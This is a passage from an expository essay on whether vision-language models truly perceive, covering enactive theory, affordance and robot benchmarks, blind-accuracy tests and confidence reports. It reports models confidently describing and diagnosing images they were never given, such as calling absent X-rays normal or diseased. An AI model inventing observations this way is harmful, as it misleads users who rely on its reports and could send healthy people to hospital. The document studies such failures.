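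There is better evidence that movement matters for learning to see. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except during sessions in which one kitten walked around while a small carriage moved the other in step with it. Both received much the same visual input. Afterwards the kittens that had walked stretched out their paws towards an approaching surface and avoided a steep drop, while the carried kittens did not. But the carried kittens may have seen the surface without having learned how to respond to it. Even if animals learn to see by moving, movement might cause seeing without being part of what seeing is.

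The second step has a similar gap. A film shot with a moving camera also contains sideways shifts. If an object shifts by 0.1 radians, the camera may have moved 10 centimetres past a thing one metre away, or one metre past a thing ten metres away. A person who moves sideways has some idea of how far they moved, so they can judge the distance. This is a clear advantage of acting, but a recording could supply the same information if it included the camera's movements.

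The recordings from Coelho Mollo and Millière's imaginary sensorigraph include motor commands. A network trained on them would learn in great detail how human movements change human input, without ever having moved. The network has mastery if mastery is a kind of knowledge, but it may seem to lack it if mastery is a practical skill, like riding a bicycle. However, its output already includes motor commands, so someone could connect it to a suitable body without retraining it. A defender of the second step would then have to say whether the network starts to perceive as soon as it is connected or only after some practice.

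The third step is true of how most vision-language models learned to process images, but no longer of everything they do. Some can crop and enlarge a picture before answering. If resizing an X-ray has erased a hairline fracture from the image, a model with access to the original file may recover it by cropping a small region at full resolution. The model has to choose where to look, and its action changes its input predictably.

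Enlarging a picture is still very different from walking up to a thing, because it magnifies everything by the same factor, whatever its distance. The two boxes stay the same size as each other however far the model zooms in. A model that crops well has learned how pictures respond to cropping. It can use this to learn more about what the camera recorded, but nothing about what was out of shot.

A model that steers a camera is closer to what O'Regan and Noë had in mind. In *Embodied GPT-5.1*, Spinelli and Martins (2026) had an OpenAI model, since superseded, control a small two-wheeled robot. They describe the model as trained on text and images, with no experience of a body. Its task was to find and touch a toy penguin. At each step it received a still picture from the robot's camera, along with all its earlier pictures and reasoning, and chose to drive forwards, reverse or turn.

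In one run the penguin was slightly to the left when the model drove the robot 60 centimetres forwards, which moved the penguin out of view. If the penguin was one metre ahead and 30 centimetres to the left, it was about 17 degrees off centre. After the drive it would have been 40 centimetres ahead and still 30 to the left, or about 37 degrees off centre, which is outside the view of a camera that covers 30 degrees on each side. The model inferred that the penguin was now to the left and turned the robot 25 degrees that way. Later in the run it lost the penguin again, turned only 8 degrees, and headed for a different penguin that it detected in the background.

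The robot touched the penguin in four of five trials. When the task was to knock the penguin over, it succeeded fully in two of five trials and partly in one. In one of these trials it hit the penguin, backed away to check whether it had fallen, saw that it was still upright and hit it again. Theories of active perception emphasise this kind of moving in order to see. Ten trials with one model can't establish how reliable it is, but they show that a model can use at least one sensorimotor contingency that it seems to have learned about from pictures and text.

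### What intervention adds

Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, including Andy Clark and Karl Friston from the literature on predictive processing, made a milder claim in *Generating meaning* (2024). They accept that brains and generative AI both learn models that predict input. The difference, they argue, is that an animal's model has to capture and control what happens when the animal acts. A passive model estimates

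P(next input | input so far)

while an active one estimates

P(next input | input so far, what I do now).

These can differ a great deal. Suppose that in street recordings the traffic light for cars nearly always turns red soon after a pedestrian stops at the kerb, because pedestrians press the button. If the button is too small to see in the footage, a passive model could learn that standing at the kerb stops the traffic. A robot that acted on this model would wait at the kerb and soon have evidence that the model was wrong.

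Pezzulo and colleagues think that testing a model in this way is essential to developing genuine understanding. Even if they are right, a passive system could still perceive some things correctly, such as a red light and a waiting pedestrian, while being wrong about what connects them. The division between passive and active systems has become less clear since 2024, because developers now train language models by trial and error on tasks such as writing code, where the model runs a program and receives the result. Much less of this training involves tasks such as looking around a room.

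In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) defend a stronger position, the enactive view that perception and action are inseparable. On this view, perceiving well means coping skilfully with the surroundings, regardless of how faithfully an internal state represents them. The view can still allow for mistakes. The stick in the water misleads people because it looks as though it would feel bent if they ran a hand along it, but it feels straight.

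Rafiee and Sutton also use a traffic light as an example, borrowed from Goddu, Noë and Thompson. A system that has watched enough video can predict green, then yellow, then red. If the light breaks, the system has no other way to cope, whereas an enactive system could investigate the fault or stop the traffic itself. They call this a difference in kind rather than in accuracy. The example doesn't quite support that, because a passive model might have seen many recordings of broken lights and of people dealing with them. But it would have no way to find out about a fault that nobody had recorded.

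They add two further requirements. The first is embodiment, because a body determines which contingencies a system can master and which things count as graspable or climbable. The second is autonomy, meaning that success and failure must come from the system's own need to keep itself going. For example, an animal that misjudges a ledge may fall and die. In their view, supervised models fail this requirement completely because people supply the correct answers. Reinforcement learning does better, since the system gathers its own data and judges actions by their consequences, but people still write the reward function.

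The programme is not yet precise enough to classify actual systems. Rafiee and Sutton themselves ask whether a software agent with tools counts as embodied, and whether self-maintenance for a machine would mean maintaining its battery, its hardware or the skills it has learned.

### Grounding without a body

People often say that a model without a body lacks "grounding", and Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that the term has at least five meanings. A system's word for dogs might be connected to dogs themselves, to how dogs look and feel, to other words such as "pet", to a database of facts about dogs, or to what two speakers have agreed to mean by it. They argue that only the first connection, which they call referential grounding, makes the word about dogs.

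A body mainly provides sensorimotor grounding. Linking the word "dog" to a stored image of a dog connects one internal state to another, but something still has to make the image about dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. Even a text-only model might meet their two conditions for it, information and selection.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a model's states can't be about the world because it has no body, but a weaker reply to the argument about perceiving. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites evidence that people born blind learn from language much of what sighted people know about how animals look, though they learn colour least well. They can think about a zebra's stripes without ever having seen stripes. Similarly, a model's states could be about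 cups without the model perceiving a cup. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim otherwise, and they leave open whether language models understand anything.

Unlike the blind person, a vision-language model given a photograph receives information from the scene itself. Whether that is enough for perceiving depends on whether the enactive theory is right, and no experiment on models can settle that directly. But experiments can show what models with little or no practice in acting fail to pick up from pictures.

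### What pictures and text leave out

If action is central to perceiving, models trained on pictures and text should do worst on questions about what a body could do in a scene. *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text* (Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 vision-language models with 2,043 people. It used 40 photographs that the laboratory had never released, so no model could have seen them in training. The 15 tasks were in five groups, covering general knowledge, affordances, senses other than sight, feelings and what would happen next. For affordances, people and models listed what someone might do in the place, told a blind person how to walk through it, and said where they would sit down to rest.

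Most of these questions have no single correct answer, so the researchers measured how similar the models' answers were to people's. A program converted each answer into a list of numbers and calculated the distance between lists. The score was:

(D − L) / (U − L)

D is the typical distance between the model's answers and people's answers about the same photograph. L is the typical distance between one person's answer and everyone else's, and U is roughly how far a person's answer about a different photograph would be from those answers. If D is 0.4, L is 0.3 and U is 0.8, the score is (0.4 − 0.3)/(0.8 − 0.3) = 0.2. A score of 0 means that the model's answers are as close to people's as people's are to each other, and a score of 1 means that they are about as far away as a person's answer about a different photograph would be.

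Scores on the affordance tasks were about 0.18 worse than the average for the other four groups. Rewording the questions helped with feelings, the other senses and predictions, but not with affordances. Rosenberg and colleagues also report that newer models did no better on affordances. That finding is less certain, because the trend was towards improvement and narrowly missed statistical significance. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also now well out of date.

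To test whether the models had simply failed to see the layout, the researchers replaced the photographs with written descriptions that gave distances and positions. Six models scored 0.22 on the walking and sitting tasks, up from 0.16 with the photographs (lower is better). When 800 new people worked from the same descriptions, they scored 0.11. People could evidently infer from the text what a body could do there, and the models were worse at it. The models did slightly better, mainly on sitting, when told that they were standing at the camera's position.

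Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that affordances may require three-dimensional experience that no photograph or caption contains. But they also found evidence that the relevant sentences may be missing from the text. People rarely write down what is obvious to anyone with a body, and captions hardly ever address a reader who might act. In sentences that contained words related to affordances or feelings, instructions on the website WikiHow used "you" or "your" more often than two large collections of captions did, by more than 90 percentage points. If missing sentences are the problem, better text might fix much of it. The score also measures resemblance to human answers, so a model could lose points for suggesting a suitable seat that nobody else had mentioned.

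Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ENACT*, used questions with checkable answers. They took recordings of a simulated robot doing 29 household activities and picked out the moments when something changed, for instance when the robot grasped a drill or opened a fridge. From these they made 8,972 questions of two kinds. In the forward task, a model sees the first picture and a list of actions in order, and has to put the shuffled later pictures in order. In the inverse task it sees the pictures in order and has to sort the actions. The table gives the percentage of neighbouring steps that came out right:

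| Task | Length of sequence | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward (order the pictures) | 3 | 84.6 | 86.1 | 93.6 |
| Forward (order the pictures) | 10 | 46.9 | 37.0 | 95.1 |
| Inverse (order the actions) | 3 | 86.3 | 87.9 | 92.1 |
| Inverse (order the actions) | 10 | 55.3 | 56.6 | 96.3 |

Some of the decline comes from the puzzles getting harder. A sequence of three leaves two pictures to arrange, which can go in only two orders, while a sequence of ten leaves nine, which can go in 362,880. But people's scores didn't decline at all, so both models, which have since been superseded, evidently had trouble keeping track of a changing scene over many steps. They sorted written actions better than pictures, so some of the difficulty lies in working out how the scene would look after an action.

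Wang and colleagues also found signs that the models had learned regularities specific to human bodies. In the forward task, GPT-5 mini attributed 9.4% of the left hand's changes to the right hand, but only 4.7% of the right hand's changes to the left. Its forward score fell by 13 percentage points when the camera was half a metre above normal eye level, and very wide lenses also lowered its scores. An enactive theorist should expect roughly this from a system that has learned from other people's pictures. It has learned how things look from human height to people who are mostly right-handed, and these regularities help it less in a different body.

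Cosmos-Reason1, one of the smaller models, was trained on data from embodied tasks, and it was generally steadier than others of its size on sequences longer than five. Training on such data may therefore help even on a test that involves no acting. In ENACT, a model arranges frames from somebody else's activity, so the test measures knowledge of what actions do rather than skill in doing them.

Since an affordance depends on the body, a model that grasps affordances should give different answers for different bodies. Stairs, for example, are a way up for someone who can walk but an obstacle for someone in a wheelchair. In an early version of *Context-Dependent Affordance Reports in Vision-Language Models*, Murad Farzulla reported that models' answers changed a great deal with the role they were told to play. The September 2026 revision withdraws the strongest claims. In the original data,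 363 of one model's 3,213 answers were empty lists, 307 of them from the chef role. The analysis had counted every comparison with an empty list as having no words in common.

Farzulla then ran a better-controlled test with 48 new photographs, asking two small models to name three objects and a use for each. The models answered as an ordinary observer, a chef, a security professional or a wheelchair user. Each question came in two wordings, and the models answered each version twice. For Qwen3.5-9B, the average distance between answers was 0.315 when the role changed, 0.300 when the wording changed and 0.295 when the same question was repeated. For a version of LLaVA, the distances were 0.284, 0.311 and 0.341. Changing the role made only slightly more difference than rewording the question for Qwen, and less for LLaVA.

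The result removes some evidence that these models adjust affordances to the perceiver, but it is poor evidence that they can't. Of the four roles, only the wheelchair user clearly has a different body, and a cup has the same use for all four. The instructions also allowed an ordinary use as an answer whenever the role didn't suggest one. A better test would ask about stairs, kerbs and high shelves, and compare the answers with what a wheelchair user can do.

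### Robots and the enactive criterion

A model that controls a robot has a body of sorts. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested nine general language models on ten household and industrial tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 simulated episodes. According to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, the simulated robot had 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model wrote code to move the robot and had five practice runs per task to develop a strategy and save instructions for itself.

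All nine models got the robot through a warehouse without moving any of the packages. Handling things was much harder. No model got a single piece of laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 trials with a dishwasher, the models together put five dishes in the rack. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, the robot had squeezed the box between its palms instead of gripping it with its fingers. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine models broke at least one dish, though the instructions had said it was fragile.

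Some of the skill in the successful episodes came from a separate controller that kept the robot balanced, so the language model never had to learn how the robot's weight shifts when it reaches. Anthropic likewise found that language models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise an already trained controller. How a model is connected to the robot can matter as much as the model itself. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright using physical robot arms. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original controls and in all 10 with controls that let it adjust its speed and send several commands at once.

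Delay is another limitation. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version, could specify the exact positions of a robot's gripper but paused for seconds before each movement. A person who feels a cup slipping tightens their grip well within a second. On an enactive view, this continuous adjustment is central to perceiving, and a system that looks, thinks and then moves does it only slowly. The same model briefly led a robotics benchmark called RoboDojo, but *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, also from Understanding Robots, attributes this to tasks that reward general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number. The model struggled with tasks that need precision, such as putting tubes in a rack.

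By a purely behavioural criterion, a system perceives its surroundings well enough if it can complete tasks in them. Astra does so in 61% of these episodes. This criterion needs some care, because a system can look competent on its usual tasks while ignoring its instructions. Xie and Alanwar tested a robot-control model that carried out its instructions in 97% of trials when only the instruction indicated what to do. When the layout of the scene had always indicated the task in training, and the researchers then gave a conflicting instruction, the model followed the instruction in none of the trials.

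Succeeding at a task isn't enough to meet the enactive criterion. Astra meets part of it, because its movements change what its camera records and it has to take account of those changes to cross a room. It is less clear whether Astra has mastered the robot's contingencies, since it keeps only a set of written instructions from its practice runs. Having notes on how to ride a bicycle is different from being able to ride one, though a system that reads its notes before every movement might still perform well. Astra doesn't meet the requirement of autonomy, because people set its tasks and nothing happens to the model if the robot falls over.

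That requirement seems too strong for perception. Some robot vacuum cleaners drive back to their charging station when the battery runs low, while others wait for someone to carry them. The first kind does more to keep itself going, but it would be strange to say that it perceives chair legs and the second kind doesn't. Autonomy may explain why anything matters to an animal, but seeing where a chair is seems to be a separate ability.

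Mastery is easier to test, because an experimenter could mirror a robot's camera image partway through a task without telling the model. People who wear goggles that swap left and right reach the wrong way at first, but cope well after days of moving about. A model that had mastered the link between its commands and its input would notice after a turn or two that things were crossing the picture in the wrong direction and correct for it, while one that relied on general knowledge of how scenes change would keep turning the wrong way. Artificial Analysis changed the room layouts and lighting between practice and evaluation, which tests whether a strategy works in a new place rather than whether a model can relearn how its own body works.

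## Checking perception from outside: does the answer depend on the input?

An experimenter can mirror a robot's camera image to find out what the robot's movements depend on. With a model that has no body, the experimenter can change or remove the picture and compare the answers. A report based on perception should change when the relevant part of the scene changes, and stop when the input stops. For example, someone watching a cup through a window will notice if the cup moves, and will say they can't see it once somebody closes the curtains.

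Accuracy alone doesn't test for this. Suppose a model says "left" for 90% of pictures in which a cup is to the left of a plate, and also for 85% of pictures in which the cup is to the right. Moving the cup hardly affects the answer:

P("left" | cup on the left) − P("left" | cup on the right) = 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05

For a good observer, the difference would be close to 1. But if the cup is on the left in 95% of the test pictures, the model still gets about 86% of them right (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.15).

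### Taking the picture away

The question about the missing chest X-ray was one of 200 that Asadi and colleagues put to models without attaching any pictures. The questions covered 20 categories, from brain scans to circuit diagrams, with ten in each. GPT-5 judged whether each answer mentioned the missing picture or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of answers that did neither, and it averaged over 60% for all the leading models in the study. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most of them.

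The invented details were often specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported the characters on a Texas number plate and a count of exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked what tissue was on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

GPT-5 described the missing X-ray as normal, but other models may report disease. Gemini 3 Pro was asked 200 times about each of five kinds of medical image without being given one, and it diagnosed disease more often than it gave normal results and refusals combined. Heart attacks and melanoma were among the most common diagnoses, so a failed upload could send a healthy person to hospital.

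These answers clearly don't come from perception, but the models may still perceive pictures they do receive. People with Anton syndrome, a rare result of damage to the visual cortex, are blind but deny it, and will confidently describe a room they can't see, even though they saw normally before the damage. A model might similarly make good use of pictures without being able to detect when it has none, especially if every question in its training came with a picture. The mirage rate mainly measures whether a model can detect that its input is missing.

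The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are now well out of date, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current systems. We also cannot assume that the rates fall with each release, because some newer models had higher rates than their predecessors.

### How much of the score is left

Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six widely used benchmarks, three of them medical, and gave the questions to four models. A model's accuracy on such questions without the images is its blind accuracy. They divided this by its accuracy with the images to get what they call the mirage score:

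mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The models averaged between 70% and 80%. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top.

The mirage score is flawed because it counts lucky guesses. If a model gets 42% without images and 60% with them, its score is 42/60 = 0.70. But if each question has four options, random guessing would get 25%. Subtracting that from both figures gives (42 − 25)/(60 − 25) = 17/35, or about 0.49. The problem is worse with yes-or-no questions, such as those in the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD. A model that gets 50% without the images and 70% with them has a mirage score of 0.71, even though it does no better than chance without the images.

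For three of the benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues give enough figures to make the correction. MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) have five options per question, and MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) has four:

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
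| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

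The corrected scores are still well above zero, so all three models could answer many of the questions from the text alone. But the images helped Gemini 3 Pro a great deal, adding about 40 points on MedXpertQA-MM. Two of the Gemini 3 Pro rows don't match Asadi and colleagues' statement that blind accuracy exceeded the gain from images in every case they tested. The blind figures in the table come from a later step of their study, so they may reflect a separate run. The correction also assumes that a model without an image always picks an option, so a model that sometimes declines to answer could score below chance.

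The study's most striking result came from a small text-only model with 3 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On questions it had not trained on, it beat all the leading vision-language models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The explanations it wrote were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

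This model should not be trusted to read X-rays. It had been trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind and had learned which answers tend to go with which wordings, while the radiologists had to rely on the X-rays. The result shows that a model can score high on a visual test, and give plausible visual reasoning, without any perception.

To find questions that can be answered without the image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse with this instruction than when they removed the images without comment. On MMMU-Pro, for example, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects, better in five and equally well in two. They suggest that a model reasons cautiously from the text when told to guess, but also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it proceeds as if it had an image. It is also possible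 that the word "guess" simply leads a model to try less hard, and the researchers didn't look inside the model to find out. Either way, designers who rely on the instruction will miss some of the questions that models can answer without the image.

### Could look, might not

Even a corrected mirage score of 1 wouldn't show that a model ignores the images it gets. A model that can say the banana in a photograph is yellow without the photograph may still use the photograph when it has it. Testing this requires showing the model a green banana and checking whether it still answers "yellow".

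The same pair of scores can come from very different models. A model that scores 42% without images and 60% with them might examine the image for every question, or only when the text doesn't suggest a good answer. Asadi and colleagues accept this and say they don't claim that models never use images.

An answer that barely depends on the image can also be right. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) ranked models' answers by how sensitive they were to the image and examined the least sensitive fifth. On the POPE benchmark, only 5% to 15% of these answers were both wrong and more confident than the model's median answer. On HallusionBench, the figure was 25% to 30% for most models. Ignoring the image evidently leads to far fewer confident errors on some tests than on others, so it can go unnoticed until the questions change.

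### Repairing the tests

The most direct fix is to delete the questions that models can answer without the images. Asadi and colleagues did this with a procedure they call B-Clean, testing three models without images and removing every question that at least one of them got right. This left 240 of 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro. The models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 fell from 76.0% to 67.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 68.0% to 68.2% and overtook it.

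Lucky guesses account for much of the loss of about three-quarters of the questions, so the loss doesn't by itself prove that the benchmarks were badly made. If three models guess independently among five options, the chance that all three get a question wrong is (4/5)³ = 0.512, so the procedure would delete about 49% of the questions even if the text contained no clues. With four options, it would delete about 58%. The procedure actually deleted 77% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74% in MedXpertQA-MM and 75% in MMMU-Pro.

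Scores on the remaining questions are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.1 got 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA with the images attached, below the 20% expected from random guessing. A score below chance is possible because the cleaning keeps only questions that the models answered wrongly without the images, so a model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

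Deleting questions that current models can answer without images also doesn't remove the clues that later models will learn to use. MMMU-Pro began by removing questions that text-only models could answer, yet the models in the table above still got 45% to 50% of it right without images.

In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend looking for clues that a model could learn, as well as those it already knows. They split a benchmark's questions into five parts, train a text-only model on the questions and answers in four of them, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been used for testing. Since the model never sees an image, any improvement must come from patterns in the text.

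On VSI-Bench, which tests spatial reasoning about videos of rooms, the training raised the text-only model's score from 24.7 to 42.7, because the answers follow patterns that a model can learn without the videos. For example, over half of the answers to the counting questions are "2". Another benchmark, CV-Bench, has similar patterns. When its questions ask which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 cases where they are an option, while a bookcase is an option in 42 cases and is never the right answer.

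Training barely changed the score on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro (34.2 before, 33.6 after). Yet GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, could answer 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions blind. The likely explanation is that GPT-4o already knew a lot about the academic subjects, whereas VSI-Bench's answers followed patterns that a model could learn from the benchmark itself. An ordinary blind test can miss such patterns, although it does detect when a model is answering from prior knowledge.

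To test whether pruning helps, Brown and colleagues used a video model trained on questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. It scored 57.1 with the videos and 44.7 without them. After they removed the 54% of questions with the most predictable answers, it scored 48.7 with the videos and 32.0 without. The gap widened from 12.4 points to 16.7, while removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4 on average.

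However, some of the patterns that pruning removes are true of the world, or at least of ordinary rooms. Dishwashers vary little in size, and a perceiver with a sensible prior would use that fact. A pruned benchmark better isolates what comes from the image, but it is less like the situations in which people use these models. Brown and colleagues let the designer decide whether to rewrite a question, vary the answers or accept the bias.

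Another repair keeps the question and changes the picture. The designer makes two images that differ in one fact, such as whether the cup is to the left or the right of the plate, and a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both. Designers of visual benchmarks have used pairs of similar images with different answers since at least 2017. The scoring makes blind guessing much less rewarding. If a model without images says "left" with probability p, its chance of getting both pictures right is

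p × (1 − p) ≤ 0.25.

A model that always says "left" gets half of the individual pictures right but none of the pairs. Knowing that cups usually stand to the right of plates doesn't help either, since each pair has one picture with the cup on the left and one with the cup on the right.

Even this test can go wrong if the pictures differ in more than the designer intended. If an editing program moved the cup and left a smudge where it used to be, a model could answer from the smudge. So an experimenter also needs to make changes that shouldn't matter, such as a new tablecloth or dimmer light, and check that the answer stays the same. The tests with altered animals and illusions only made changes that should alter the answer, and they showed that models gave the usual answer to an unusual picture.

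### Silhouettes, fur and crosses

Changing the picture can also reveal which features an answer depends on. In a study published in *iScience* in September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared more than 200 vision networks with people. According to Deutschlandfunk (2026), they altered 240 images in several ways. Some became black silhouettes, and others became patches of texture, such as fur, with no outline. A third group were filled with many small copies of an object, which kept its inner details but removed its overall outline.

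None of the networks fully matched the pattern of human successes and failures. They did worse than people whenever recognition depended on overall shape alone. According to the Swiss financial news site cash.ch, networks trained on images and text together were generally closer to people, but lost this advantage when the researchers disrupted the overall shape or tested it on its own.

In another experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still easily named a cat or a butterfly. Most of the networks failed completely, labelling the pictures as crossword puzzles, window grilles or chain mail. He said that current models don't fully resemble people even though they have trained on huge numbers of photographs that people took. The journal quoted this remark, and the Spanish news agency EFE repeated it in *La inteligencia artificial no es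 tan buena como los humanos*.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) used pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named either the shape or the texture, they named the shape 95.9% of the time. For three well-known networks of the period, the figure was between 17.2% and 42.9%. Baker, Lu and colleagues found in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) that rearranging the parts of a silhouette impaired people's recognition much more than a network's, while altering the fine detail of its edges impaired the network's recognition more.

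Giving the cat an elephant's skin changes a network's answer, so the answer does depend on the picture, and it would be hasty to conclude that these networks don't see. They rely on the skin, which really is in the picture, where a person relies on the outline. "Chain mail" is also not an absurd description of a picture full of small crosses, particularly for a network that has to choose one label from a list.

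Other animals see differently from people too. Monkeys can learn to sort pictures by many rules, such as living things versus objects, and apply them to new pictures. But they fail with categories that depend on human culture, as Wang (2026) explains in *Visual Categorization*, a commentary in the journal *eLife*. In this respect they behave more like networks trained on images alone than like people, but this doesn't mean they can't see the pictures.

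Researchers who study shape often draw a similarly modest conclusion. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, for example, treats differences between people and networks as signs that they recognise objects using different strategies. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) goes further, calling the choice between shape and texture artificial because a robust system would combine them.

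The plain silhouettes are more troubling than the crosses. When a cat's outline contains an elephant's skin, the network has to favour one cue over the other, and neither choice is simply wrong. A black silhouette has no competing texture, so a network that can't tell it shows a cat has missed something people can see clearly. The network may fail partly because silhouettes look nothing like the photographs it trained on, as the 2018 texture paper points out, but it has still missed the cat.

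Seeing differently counts as a failure to see only with respect to a particular fact. A person who can't distinguish red from green misses one difference between two apples but may see everything else about them. Commercial chatbots have similar gaps. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were excellent at recognising objects but bad at comparing the lengths of lines or unfamiliar shapes when researchers gave them the sort of tests an eye clinic might use. An engineer who wants a car to recognise pedestrians in fog needs it to get the outline right, whether or not a monkey would respond the same way.

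### A witness's confidence

A user usually has one picture and one answer, with no altered copies to compare, so the natural check is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct. Researchers generally judge these estimates by calibration, or how closely the stated probabilities match how often the model is right. If the model gives each of 100 answers a 90% chance of being correct, about 90 of them should be.

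*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models* argues that calibration is the wrong standard, or at least an insufficient one, for confidence stated in words. Calibration suits measurements, such as the probability a model assigns to its next token, but "I'm 95% sure" is more like a witness's testimony. A witness should have reasons, and their confidence should depend on those reasons. If a lawyer shows that the street lamp was broken that night, a good witness becomes less sure of the colour of the car. Philosophers call such information a defeater because it undermines the grounds for a belief.

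A model can be perfectly calibrated on average even if its confidence doesn't depend on how clear the picture is. For example, a model might report 80% confidence for every picture, and get 96 of 100 clear pictures right and 64 of 100 foggy ones. It is right about 160 of 200, which is exactly 80%, but its confidence is too low for the clear pictures and too high for the foggy ones.

Someone who prefers calibration could reply that we should check it separately for clear and foggy pictures, a test this model would fail. This is a good reply, and it suggests that the paper goes too far in calling the use of calibration a category error. Still, an experimenter has to know which groups to check, and no set of groups covers everything that might count against an answer. Calibration also doesn't measure whether the reasons a model gives are related to its confidence.

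The paper tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 images by adding noise, covering parts of the objects, challenging its answers in words, and applying pressure without giving a reason. A model that reports reliably on what it sees should become less confident in the first two cases, consider the challenge on its merits, and ignore the pressure. Claude gave specific visual reasons for its answers, but its confidence stayed close to the maximum when the images were mildly degraded, even as the evidence it cited got weaker. With only 30 images and one model, the test illustrates this failure but can't show how common it is.

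In an earlier example, from *Know What You do not Know* (2025), GPT-4V correctly reported a tag on an animal's ear and gave its confidence as 95%. With noise added to the picture, it answered that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence.

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) bears on whether a model's confidence depends on its reasons. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, wrote out what it saw and how it reasoned, then rated its confidence in each from 0 to 10. The researchers varied parts of what the model had written and measured how far its ratings shifted, on a scale where 0 means no change. Its confidence in what it saw shifted by 0.1 or less in roughly 64% to 73% of cases. In a version of the model trained to be better calibrated, that share rose to between 70% and 79%. If anything, the training had weakened the link between the model's stated confidence and its stated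 grounds.

The tests apply whether or not a model can testify. One might object that it can't, because a witness vouches for what they say and can be held to it, whereas a model may only give readings, as a thermometer does. Either way, "95% sure" is useful to someone looking at a blurred X-ray only if the model would have given a higher figure for a sharp one. A missing X-ray is the strongest possible reason not to trust a report on it, so the confident reports that models wrote without one fail as testimony even when the patient turns out to be healthy.

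A model's internal state may also indicate its errors better than the confidence it states. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared two small models' stated confidence on degraded images with a measure taken from inside the models. The internal measure tracked errors that the stated confidence did not.

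## Checking perception from inside: is the content there, and is it used?

Suppose someone shows a vision-language model a red square, a green circle and a blue triangle in a row, and asks for the colour of the shape to the left of the circle. The model answers "red", and if the square and the triangle change places, it answers "blue". Its answer depends on the picture, but we can't tell from its answers whether any of its internal states represents the square as to the left of the circle, or what went wrong if it gets the colour wrong. To find out, researchers have to read the model's activations and change them.

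Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

1. The activations carry information about the property.
2. The system uses that information to do its task.
3. The activations can misrepresent the property.

Most theories of content include some form of these conditions, and Harding's main contribution is to describe an experiment for each. The paper's examples come from language models, but the experiments work the same way with images.

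### Reading the activations

The experiment for the first criterion is to train a probe, in this case to tell from the activations which side of the circle the square is on. Its average error on new pictures gives an estimate of the least information the activations must carry:

information ≥ H(side) − average loss of the probe

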